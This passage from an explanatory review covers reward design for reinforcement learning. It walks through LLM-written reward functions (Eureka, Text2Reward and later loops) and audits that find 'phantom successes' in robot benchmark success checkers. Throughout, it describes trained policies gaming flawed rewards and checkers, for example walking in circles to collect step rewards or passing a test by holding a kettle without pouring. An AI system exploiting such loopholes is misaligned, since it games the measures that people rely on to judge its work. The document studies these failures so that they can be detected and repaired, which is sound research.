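Driving and waiting then yield the same average reward at 9.1/1.8, or about five successful crossings per crash, which corresponds to $p = 0.835$. Including the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car covers about 5.6 crossings, or 0.11 km, per collision. Driving yields more reward on average than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this threshold shifts only to about one in eight.

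The strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to match even those drivers' crash rate.

One objection is that an untrained policy can't learn to drive under such a penalty. It crashes constantly, so it would correctly learn not to move, like the walking robot that falls at once to avoid further penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a competent policy, or keep the penalty small at first and raise it to its true value as driving improves. They had not tested either approach on these rewards. The papers also compared learning methods in simulation, and none of their rewards had to control a car on a public road.

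The same calculation works for any robot that can either do nothing safely or attempt something risky, because it needs only the returns for success, failure and doing nothing. In the cube task, suppose the arm earns 1.5 points per step for the 50 steps it takes to pick up the cube. It then either holds the cube at the marker for the other 200 steps, for a total return of 75 + 600 = 675 points, or drops it off the table, for a return of 75. Resting the gripper against the cube for the whole episode returns 250. The indifference point is 175/425, or about 0.4 successes per drop, so lifting has the higher expected return even if the arm drops the cube in seven attempts out of ten. That may be acceptable for a wooden cube. If the object were a glass and the designer would accept at most one drop in 100 attempts, the reward would need a penalty of about 42,000 points for a drop.

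### Measuring whether a reward ranks attempts correctly

The driving checks compare two or three outcomes at a time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to a whole ranking with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward matches a person's preferences among behaviours. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) computes it as Kendall's tau between the person's ranking of a set of attempts and the reward's ranking of the same attempts. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The attempts all begin in the same state, so correctly applied potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every return and leaves the coefficient unchanged.

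Four attempts at the cube task show how it works. Each approach earns 1.5 points per step:

| Attempt | Designer's rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches in 100 steps, then holds steadily | 1 | 600 |
| Approaches in 40 steps, then dips on every hundredth step | 2 | 688 |
| Rests the gripper against the cube | 3 | 250 |
| Drops the cube off the table after 40 steps | 4 | 60 |

The reward agrees with the designer on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The reversed pair is the one that matters, because the reward scores the dipping hold above the real one, but the coefficient weights all pairs equally. If nobody had thought to include the dipping hold, the coefficient would be 1.

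That makes the choice of attempts crucial. For each of three simulated tasks (pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 attempts saved at different stages of training a policy on the true reward. Such a sample may contain few of the behaviours that a wrong reward would encourage. Even on this sample, rewards that a language model wrote from an extremely detailed description of the true reward were often no better aligned than rewards it wrote without one. Rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of imagined attempts were much better aligned. No people took part; the preferences came from the true reward or from a language model.

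When real people supply the preferences, the coefficient is only as reliable as what they state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that stated preferences could mislead the design process if they don't reflect people's true beliefs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards by hand to learning them. In both cases, computing the coefficient requires no training run, unlike rating how a trained robot behaves.

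### Is trial and error really a problem?

An engineer could reply that nobody writes a perfect reward at the first attempt, that designers discover what they forgot to specify by watching a policy fail and then revise the reward, and that the customer receives only the resulting policy. The studies partly support this. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had already removed them. In Booth's study, half of the participants identified a specific error at least once before changing their reward.

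But iteration removes only the faults that show up in the runs the designer watches. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial ones, which gives it more time to find a loophole. The same risk arises when someone else reuses the reward with a stronger algorithm, as happened with HalfCheetah's cartwheel. A reward tuned around one algorithm also favors that algorithm unfairly in comparisons, which is a serious flaw if the reward is a benchmark's reference. The case for iteration is therefore strongest when a team trains one policy, tests it thoroughly and never uses the reward again. Language models that write rewards now go through the same process automatically and have the same weakness.

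Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of iteration on rewards. Designers may tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may revise the true reward when a policy's behaviour changes their view of what the task should be. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn.

Other work tries to get more information from each round of reward design. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had people write grid-world rewards either for one map at a time or for all maps together, and treated what they wrote as evidence about the reward they intended. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for test situations likely to expose a bad reward. In its driving example, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a kind of scene that a standard measure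 of difficulty had rated as easy. Choosing situations this way led to better rewards than choosing them at random or by difficulty, but the designers in that experiment were also simulated.

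## Experiments with language models that write rewards

Researchers can ask a language model for hundreds of rewards for the same task, changing one condition at a time, which would have been impractical with Booth's thirty experts. Models often write rewards that train good policies, but the quality varies greatly between attempts. Most systems therefore generate many rewards and keep the one that scores best on a test, so their results depend heavily on that test.

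### The loop

Ma and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with Eureka, which repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the environment's code that computes the robot's observations, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains one policy on each reward.
3. A hand-written benchmark score grades the policies, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best one.
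4. GPT-4 receives the code of that reward, with figures showing how the score and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

The revision prompt contains advice that a human designer would recognise. The language model should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, rescale or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and shrink any term that dwarfs the others. Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each final reward took up to 400 training runs to produce.

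The researchers tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten simulated robots. Its rewards did at least as well as the expert-written reference rewards on 24 of them: all nine of the simulator's own tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. These 24 tasks make up the 83 per cent on which the abstract reports that Eureka outperformed experts, so that figure evidently includes ties. The comparison favoured the experts in that the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to their rewards. It also favoured Eureka, because each final reward had been chosen from hundreds of candidates using the same score that later graded it, though the grading used five new training runs.

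Two controls indicate that both repeated rounds and detailed feedback matter. Writing 32 rewards at once did worse than writing two rounds of 16. Giving GPT-4 only the overall score, without the separate terms, cut the average result on the simulator's nine tasks by 28.6 per cent. Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the expert's reward, and the results beat both that reward and the one Eureka wrote unaided on every task they tried. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. That fits Booth's study, where people chose four numbers that looked sensible but together rewarded endless drinking.

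### What a hand-written score lets through

Eureka's appendix prints each task description beside the score that selects the rewards, and some of the pairs don't match.

| Task | What the description asks for | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Pour water from the kettle into the bucket | Spout within 0.05 of the bucket |
| GraspAndPlace | Pick up the object and put it into the bucket | Block within 0.2 of the bucket |
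| PushBlock | Push each of two blocks to its goal | 1 for both blocks, 0.5 for the left one alone, 0 for the right one alone |
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Handle distance below 0.5 |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Handle distance above 0.5 |

A policy can pass the kettle test by holding a level kettle over the bucket without pouring. In both door tasks, the description contradicts the task's name. If the handle distance is the gap between the handles of a double door, the descriptions are backwards, not the names. In that case, a reward that followed the description would score zero, and the loop would discard it.

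A longer search doesn't correct an error in the score and may make the error more harmful. Suppose one reward in fifty leads to a policy that exploits the error. A set of 80 independently written rewards would include at least one such reward about 80 per cent of the time, and the loop would keep it unless a proper solution scored as high.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark score may not match what people want, and ran a small trial without it on the task of making a humanoid run. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, using a person's remarks on the humanoid's gait instead of training figures. Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting runner and the best runner from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the new runner, although it was slower and so scores lower on the benchmark, which measures only forward progress. The trial compared only one policy from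 each method, so it shows that people's preferences can contradict the score but not how often they do.

### Instructions that leave something open

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used no search. GPT-4 received an instruction, a compact summary of the environment written as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. Some prompts also included an expert's reward for a similar task. The system ran the generated code and returned any error messages to GPT-4, which reduced the share of faulty code from 10 per cent to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with the generated rewards performed about as well as those trained with expert rewards, or better. *TEXT2REWARD* did not use benchmark scores to select rewards, so this result is better evidence than Eureka's of what a model can infer from an instruction alone.

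Text2Reward revises its rewards using feedback from a person, who watches a video of the trained policy and comments on it in ordinary words. One instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, but it didn't specify which way up. With the first policy, the robot lay the wrong way up for the user, who replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". The next reward produced the posture the user wanted. Xie and colleagues also judged 98 of 100 attempts at lying down successful, but a success rate for this instruction means little until somebody decides which posture counts.

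In their other example, which concerns style, a robot can open a cabinet by pulling either the handle or the edge of the door. Pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A success checker that measured only the door's angle would accept both methods, but a person watching the video would notice the difference.

Feedback also helped with a task that was clear but hard, stacking one cube on another. Two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100 per cent when the first reward had drawn on an expert's example. Without such an example, the rate rose less. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, based only on videos and learning curves. They compared results before and after feedback, so part of the gain may have come from letting GPT-4 try again.

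### Changing the words of the instruction

A more direct way to study ambiguity is to change the instruction and measure what happens. The nearest example for rewards is *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), in which a language model ranks attempts to help adjust a reward. When told to "open the cabinet drawer", the model treated the drawer as either open or closed. It ranked the attempts that opened the drawer by how well the gripper lined up with it and ignored how far the drawer had moved. Adding "as much as possible" to the instruction removed the ambiguity. The model's first reading was defensible, since a drawer pulled out 5 cm is open. Eureka's score for a similar cabinet requires an opening of more than 0.39, which nobody could infer from the instruction.

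The experiments with more data tested systems that use language in other ways. In *FuRL* (2024), the reward comes from a model that compares camera images with the instruction. On two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer, a detailed instruction could speed up learning, and the meaningless instruction "None" usually did badly. *RoboInspector* (2025) had language models write the control program itself, for 168 combinations of task, instruction and model. On three simple tasks, the success rate rose from about 70 per cent with the vaguest wording to 82 per cent with the most detailed.

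More detail does not always help. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) kept an apple in a fixed position and reworded the instruction for a vision-language-action model called π0.5. Performance fell when the instruction had too little detail or too much. With "Put the apple away", the arm moved at random. These models learned from pairs of instructions and movements, so they may have trouble with unfamiliar wording that a reward-writing model would handle easily. But Hatgis-Kessell also found that an extremely detailed description often failed to improve written rewards.

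None of these experiments compared several wordings of the same task by generating many rewards from each and grading all the resulting policies with one fixed test. The closest evidence comes from *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands that turn objects by touch. Giving the model a fuller description of the environment, with the name and type of every available variable, greatly reduced code failures and improved the policies.

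### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

Wang and colleagues studied why generated rewards fail. Nine of their 13 environments are grid worlds, in which a simple agent moves from square to square. The other four are two simulated arms that reach for a target and two simulated runners. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the rewards. In DoorKey-8×8, the task behind their main result, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

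They found two recurring faults. One is *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function gave 0.02 for every forward move, and the agent walked in circles and finished the task about 5 per cent of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever earns a discounted total of 2, so it beats reaching the goal, which earns at most 1 in this family of grid worlds. The other fault is a misread interface, where the code uses the wrong number for an action or tries to read information that the environment doesn't supply.

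Their remedy adds a diagnosis to the loop. After a trial of 500 episodes, a program warns the model of possible reward hacking if the mean shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 0.2. Another warning says that the shaping may be too weak if both figures are below 0.1. The model can revise its reward up to three times. On DoorKey, success rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent. The controls make it much less clear that the warnings caused the improvement:

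| Source of the shaping reward | DoorKey-8×8, success (%) | KeyCorridor, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Model, one attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Model, revisions after seeing only the figures | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Model, revisions with figures and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Model, revisions with figures, list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Model, best of three separate attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
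| People | 100.0 | 29.2 |

Trying again with the figures alone helped little on KeyCorridor, a harder task with a locked room. Most of the gain came with the fixed list of faults, which is the same for every reward regardless of diagnosis. With ten runs per condition, the further gain from the warnings can't be distinguished from chance.

In a stricter test, the model received the list and a complete description of the interface before its first attempt. Revision with warnings then raised Haiku's success on DoorKey from 79 to 95 per cent but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 52 to 47 per cent. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained between 0 and 16 points. None of the six changes was statistically significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. A rival procedure issued no warnings and instead chose among several rewards by their results, using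 the same number of model calls and training episodes. Its average success was higher on both tasks, but this advantage was not reliable either.

Haiku's first attempts succeeded about 21 percentage points more often with the fuller prompt than with the basic one on both tasks. The size of this gain is uncertain because results vary so much between runs, but misread interfaces disappeared from the code that Wang and colleagues accepted, so that fault came at least partly from what people had left out of the prompt. But more text did not always help. Removing plain-language messages about events from the prompt and the reward's inputs made little difference on DoorKey. On KeyCorridor, it raised success from 55 to 87 per cent in a test with five runs, apparently because the messages had led the model to write overly specific rules.

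### Why the warning misfires on robots

The warning compares reward with success, so it needs a success checker. The two runners, HalfCheetah and Hopper, have none. The program recorded their success rate as zero while their returns reached about 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms from its reward. On Hopper, the loop ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's default reward over the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with one based on whether the return was rising or falling. The false alarms stopped, but the results did not reliably improve.

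False alarms also occurred in the grid worlds. In a test with three runs per condition, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent. The bonus for picking up a key is typically 0.2, so an agent that has learned to collect the key and open the door, but hasn't yet found the goal, could easily pass 0.5 in reward with no successes. The rule would treat it the same as an agent that walks in circles.

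The rule can also miss reward hacking. If the success checker for the cube task omitted the two-second hold, a policy that swung the cube through the marker would have a high reward and a high success rate, so no warning would appear.

Another reason to be cautious about applying the DoorKey result to robots is that the choice of reward may matter less for them. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds. The choice of reward accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in success on DoorKey but about 7 per cent on Hopper, although both estimates are rough. When the choice of reward has little effect on success, correcting the reward can't help much. On the simulated seven-jointed arm, the complete procedure raised success from 6.5 to 12.8 per cent, which is still far from solving the task.

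### Terms that merely accompany success

Reward terms that sound relevant can also cause errors. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for lifting a pot with two hands that included the pot's upward speed. Upward speed added up over an episode amounts to the height gained, so the term should do little to change which policy is best. According to the paper, however, it damaged learning because the speed fluctuates so much during contact that it hides the useful signal. In a second task, the policy received a reward for open scissors and held them slightly open to collect it without finishing the task.

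Yang and colleagues counted both problems among the rewards that two search methods generated for the 20 two-handed tasks from Eureka's study. With Eureka, 21.2 per cent of the rewards led to no learning, and 10.4 per cent led to a high reward without success. With URDP, a later method, the figures were 12.6 and 4.7 per cent. These appear to be shares of all the rewards generated, many of which a search would discard. The 10.4 and 4.7 per cent figures also exclude any policy that fooled the success test, because it would count as a success.

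To find out which reward terms matter, Yang and colleagues varied the terms' weights on 14 tasks, trained a policy with each set of weights and recorded its benchmark score. From these results and step-by-step records of the attempts, they estimated a graph of which terms affect the score. They then told a language model to give zero weight to any term with no path to the score in the graph. On six new tasks, the resulting rewards reached an average success rate of 0.85 without further revision. When the language model instead guessed the graph from the task description and the list of observations, with everything else unchanged, the average fell to 0.09.

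That comparison isolates the value of experimental data over a plausible guess. It doesn't measure how well the model writes rewards on its own, because the prompt required it to follow the graph, and a wrong graph would make it delete useful terms. "Causal" here means only that a term affects the benchmark score. In the kettle task, one of the six new ones, the graph can identify what brings the spout to the bucket, but it contains no information about whether any water comes out.

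### When the model also writes the test

People supplied the test behind all of these success figures. Ma and colleagues used it both to choose rewards and to grade them, so an error in the test can't show up in their results. On the manipulation tasks, Xie and colleagues used it only for grading, so their results measure what the model can do from an instruction alone. Wang and colleagues kept the test fixed and changed the feedback, and Yang and colleagues changed the source of the graph.

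*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which a language model, rather than a person, writes the measure that selects the rewards. A person supplies a description of the robot and the objective. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, writes the rewards, proposes measures of performance, turns them into code and writes a function that ranks the candidates. It does this three times, and the resulting programs vote on the best reward.

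They ran the whole procedure ten times on each of five tasks. They also repeated it with measures that people had written, which isolates the effect of the source. Measures that the model never saw in the first version graded the final rewards, on policies trained from four new random seeds:

| Task and outside measure | Default reward | Model's measures, best run | Model's measures, average run | Human measures, average run |
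|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: squared pole angle, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 3.40 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Measures written by humans clearly helped on the quadcopter and the ant, but made little difference on the humanoid and the cabinet. Whoever wrote the measures, the average run did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls also ran Eureka's loop with the same small model, and its average result was below the default too. Eureka's original success was also the best of several searches, so it is weak evidence of what a single search would produce.

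LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on four of the five tasks, which is the basis for the claim that it needs no human measure. But the best of the ten runs was chosen using outside measures that people wrote. A user without such a measure would need another way to choose. The task descriptions also helped the model a good deal. The cart-pole description states that upright means a pole angle of zero, and the outside measure is the squared pole angle. For the cabinet, the outside measure counts the drawer as open from 0.35, while Eureka's score for the same four words, "open the cabinet door", starts at 0.39.

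When one model writes both the reward and the final test, there is no independent measure to reveal a mistake they share. Suppose a model omits the cube's two-second hold from 20 per cent of the rewards and 20 per cent of the tests it writes. If the omissions are independent, both the reward and the test lack the hold in 4 per cent of tasks, and the test would reveal a faulty reward in another 16 per cent. If both omissions come from the same misreading of the description, which could easily happen when the description never mentions two seconds, both lack the hold in 20 per cent of tasks and the test reveals none of the faulty rewards. In any task where both lack the hold, the reported success rate could still be 100 per cent.

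Several systems now have a language model write both the reward and the success function. Turcato and colleagues used GPT-4 for this in ARCHIE. In *Video2Policy* (2025), which builds simulated tasks from internet videos, GPT-4o writes eight drafts of the task code, including the success function, and picks the one it judges most reasonable. Later rounds rewrite only the reward and keep the version with the highest success rate, so any error in the success function remains and affects every choice. *SEES* (2026) goes furthest by using one function, written by GPT-5.6-Sol, as the reward, the success condition and the rule that ends the episode. The three can't contradict each other, but the function can still be far from what the person meant.

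SEES at least checks its generated functions against official ones that people wrote. The two agreed on the outcome of 95.9 per cent of 900 recorded attempts at 18 household tasks, including every attempt in 13 of the tasks. The 37 or so disagreements were therefore all in the other five tasks, where they affected about 15 per cent of attempts. The attempts came from an existing robot model, GR00T N1.5, not from a policy trained on the generated functions. Training would push such a policy towards states that the generated function accepts, including any that the official function would reject and that GR00T never reached.

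## Audits of success conditions

The official success functions that SEES used as its standard can be wrong too. Benchmark designers usually test a success checker on expert demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, for instance, uses a starting scene for evaluation only if a scripted expert passes the checker in it. This confirms that the checker accepts one good way of doing the task, but doesn't show whether it passes a trained policy that stops halfway or does the task differently. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and concluded that written rules take few resources to apply but are credible only if they accurately represent the task.

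*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for checker errors in three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0 (two-armed tabletop tasks), RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo (simulated and real tests). A *phantom success* is an attempt that the checker accepts although it doesn't fulfil the instruction. For example, a robot passes RoboTwin's "shake bottle" task by lifting the bottle 3 cm without shaking it. A *silent failure* is an attempt that fulfils the instruction but is rejected by the checker. "Pick dual bottles" asks for one bottle in each arm, but the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table.

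### From a line of code to a picture

The audit uses SimAudit, a pipeline in which a language model acts as an agent that can write and run programs. The agent reads the instruction, the checker's code, the evaluation loop and any scripted expert. It first writes down what must be true for the task to count as done, based only on the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, based only on the code. Keeping these descriptions separate makes the agent less likely to read the checker's conditions into the instruction.

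One RoboTwin task asks the robot to place an object on a stand. Its checker reports success whenever the horizontal distance between the object and the stand is at most 3 cm and the latest command to each gripper was to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand. For each task, the agent proposes up to four states in which the checker's result should differ from a person's judgment, predicts that result, and names the line of code responsible. One state it proposed for this task was an object held above the stand and never set down.

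The agent then wrote a short program to create that state in the unmodified simulator. The program picked up a computer mouse using the benchmark's own motions, carried it over the stand and commanded the gripper to open. The original checker returned false before the command and true one physics step later, while the fingers were still closed around the mouse, 21 cm above the stand.

A separate model reviews each case in which the checker gave the predicted verdict. It receives the instruction, images from several cameras and the verdict, but not the code. It rejects a case if the images contradict the claim or don't show it, or if the state could arise only by teleporting an object into place. Several states that expose the same flaw in one task count as one defect.

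Across 142 tasks, the agent proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. The review removed about two-thirds of the cases that reached it. Of the 91 cases from RoboTwin, it rejected 37 because a robot could not reach the state, 19 because the claim was wrong and 3 because the images didn't show it. Removing one duplicate left 31.

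Two people examined the images for all 61 defects and confirmed every one. They also found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected cases, so the reviewer probably discarded no more than about five real defects in total. These checks don't cover flaws the agent didn't look for or states its programs failed to create, so the 49 faulty tasks, about a third of those audited, are a minimum. Each task took 18 minutes and cost $0.78 in model calls, or about $110 for the whole audit.

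### Five causes

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Defects | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | "Shake bottle" never tests for shaking | Phantom success |
| Proxy signal | 16 | The command to the gripper stands in for the position of its fingers | 10 phantom successes, 6 silent failures |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | Silent failure |
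| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | Phantom success |
| Transient success | 3 | Three stacked blocks pass while they are toppling | Phantom success |

The mix of errors differs greatly between benchmarks. RoboCasa365 had 17 phantom successes and one silent failure, RoboDojo had three phantom successes and nine silent failures, and RoboTwin had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. High simulated success rates are therefore not always inflated, and RoboDojo's checkers mostly err by missing real successes.

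These differences come from how each benchmark's checkers work. Many RoboCasa365 tasks test placement with the same few functions, which check only contact and horizontal distance, so these tasks all have the same weakness. Fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and an upside-down mug under a coffee machine's spout counts as ready for coffee. RoboDojo's checkers often require a particular orientation even when a half turn makes no visible difference, as with the digit 8 or a tape measure.

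RoboTwin's checkers produce both false failures and false successes because they treat a gripper as open only if the last command was above 0.8, and as closed only if it was below 0.2. A policy that sets a cup on its coaster and withdraws the arm fails if its last gripper command was 0.7. A policy can also pass after sending the command to open but before the fingers have moved.

Some of these phantom successes are only premature. In ten RoboTwin defects, the checker reported success while the gripper still held the object. When the researchers let those ten test programs continue and commanded the gripper to open, the object ended up in the right place every time. But RoboTwin ends the episode at the first success, so its record doesn't show whether a policy was about to let go or never would. The same rule hides the opposite problem with the toppling blocks, where the checker's result changes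 back to false within 60 milliseconds, after the benchmark has already recorded a success.

### Repairing the checkers

The team repaired each checker in a fixed order. They first changed what it measures, so that it treats an object as held if parts of the gripper exert force on it and as released if they don't. They then added conditions that the instruction states and removed those it doesn't. Finally, they required the conditions to hold for one second before an attempt counts as a success. They changed a threshold only if the threshold itself was the defect.

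A repair could make a task too hard or fail to remove the defect, so Song and colleagues tested for both problems. The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. Song and colleagues also tested them on the states that had exposed the 61 defects. Both tests used states known in advance, so the repaired checkers could still be wrong in other states, as the originals were.

The one-second rule is also a requirement that an instruction might not state. It sensibly excludes falling objects, but half a second or two seconds would also be defensible. The cube task required the same choice of duration, which its designer left out of the description.

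### Re-scoring released policies

The researchers then ran policies that other teams had released and applied both versions of the checker to the same attempts. This table shows some of the results:

| Policy | Benchmark | Success, original checker (%) | Success, repaired checker (%) | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| X-VLA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 64.9 | 61.6 | 4.7 |
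| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| GR00T N1.5, all training data | RoboCasa365 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | RoboCasa365 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 5.4 |
| Rex-M1 | RoboDojo | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

VPP's 9.1 per cent is the largest share of changed verdicts in the study, but it covers only 11 RoboDojo tasks, all with known defects. With ten scenes per task, it represents about ten attempts. Policies on RoboCasa365 also attempted only tasks with known defects, 13 in total, and two further policies there had no changed verdicts. The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 tasks and range from 3.1 to 5.6 per cent.

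Effects on single tasks were much larger than the averages. In RoboTwin's "click bell", the simulator can report a contact point across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a gripper that stops just above the bell passes. With the repaired checker, X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95 to 20 per cent and all of π0.5's successes became failures, while LingBot-VA's successes all still passed. On "move stapler pad", Evo-1 had no successes under the original checker but succeeded in most attempts under the repaired one. The original checker had failed it for placing the stapler on the pad a few degrees off an angle that the instruction doesn't specify.

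The number of defects with a given cause poorly predicts how many verdicts it affects. Of the 205 changed verdicts in the breakdown for the five RoboTwin policies, 92 involved pressing something without touching it, and 50 involved successes that lasted less than a second. Only 15 involved grasps judged by the gripper command, although reliance on that command caused 15 of RoboTwin's 31 defects. One likely reason is that the robot kept moving after the original checker's verdict during re-scoring, so a policy that let go a moment later could still pass.

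The repairs changed some of the gaps between policies but not their ranking on any of the three benchmarks. VPP trailed Rex-M1 by 5.5 percentage points before the repairs and by 0.9, or about one attempt, after them.

### Audits by hand

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found errors in success checkers while studying ways to speed up vision-language-action models. These methods approximate the original model's computation, so they shouldn't make a robot more capable, yet on some tasks the faster versions scored higher. The researchers plotted the recorded paths of the gripper and the objects against the region the checker accepts, then inspected the code and videos where something looked wrong. They then extended the search to seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design limitations.

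In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A faster version of π0.5 knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, the bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the checker counted this as a success. Chen and colleagues then required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell. The faster version's success rate dropped from 28 to 22 per cent, while the original model's stayed at 24.

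Their audit also covers faults that arise when a benchmark sets up a task. In LIBERO-PRO, a program took the instruction from an old file name, so the policy received "turn on the stove" while the checker required the stove to be off. In RoboCasa, an object's starting counter can also be its target counter, so the task is complete before the robot moves. A reviewer who reads the instruction and the checker separately could easily miss such faults.

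Other results depended on a threshold with no obviously correct value. In a scanning task, the original model scored 5 points lower than a faster version when the sideways tolerance was 25 mm, but 8 points higher when it was 50 mm.

The two audits also disagree about some tasks. Chen and colleagues say the checker for RoboTwin's "adjust bottle" enforces something the instruction leaves out, while Song and colleagues say it should test an orientation but doesn't. Both could be right if they mean different aspects of the bottle's position or different wordings of the instruction. The audits also report different flaws in the bin task, where SimAudit found that a bottle still in the gripper can pass. A second audit would probably find more defects in the other tasks.

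Both audits generally take the instruction as the standard, but the instruction may not match what the designer meant. In "place shoe", the checker accepted a shoe on the mat only if its toe pointed left. Chen's team made it accept the opposite direction too, and the original model's success rate rose from 65 to 74 per cent. In the task list in RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, the instruction for one shoe is only to place it on the mat, but the one for two shoes adds "with the shoe tip pointing to the left". The designers probably wanted the same direction in both tasks and forgot to say so in one. Relaxing the checker is fair to a policy that was never told about the direction, but adding the missing words to the instruction would be closer to what the designers apparently intended.

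### Why rankings changed in one audit and not the other

Fixing bugs often changed the ranking of methods in Chen's audit but did not change the ranking of policies in Song's. Chen's team compared four versions of the same model, often on single tasks, and started with tasks whose scores looked suspicious. Song's team compared different policies by their average scores over many tasks. Small errors can easily change rankings like Chen's but are less likely to change rankings like Song's.

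Some of the reversals are also too small to mean much. On one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the original model went from last to first, but all four versions were within 0.2 points of each other before the fixes and within one point afterwards. The increase in the original model's success rate, from 0.4 to 53.2 per cent, is more important. The largest reversal came from correcting the physics. RoboTwin often gives objects a default mass of 10 grams. In a task with a fan, more realistic masses moved the original model from 21 points behind a faster version to 5 points ahead.

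Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, accept the checkers' results and examine what a high score proves. From published average scores alone, they could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8 per cent of claimed records on the popular benchmark LIBERO. When differences between policies are this uncertain, neither a stable ranking nor a reversed one is much evidence about the checkers.

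They also show that a benchmark score can mislead even when the checker is right about every attempt. They trained a small model that received a learned code for each LIBERO task in place of the written instruction. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, so a high score there doesn't show that a policy understands instructions. On CALVIN, another benchmark, the official test always starts the blocks in the same positions. Moving them within the range used in training reduced X-VLA's average from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14.

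### False successes in training data

Many policies learn by copying recorded attempts that an automatic check has marked as successful. If the check passes a failed attempt, the policy learns to copy the failure. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested how well a second program could find these mislabeled attempts afterwards.

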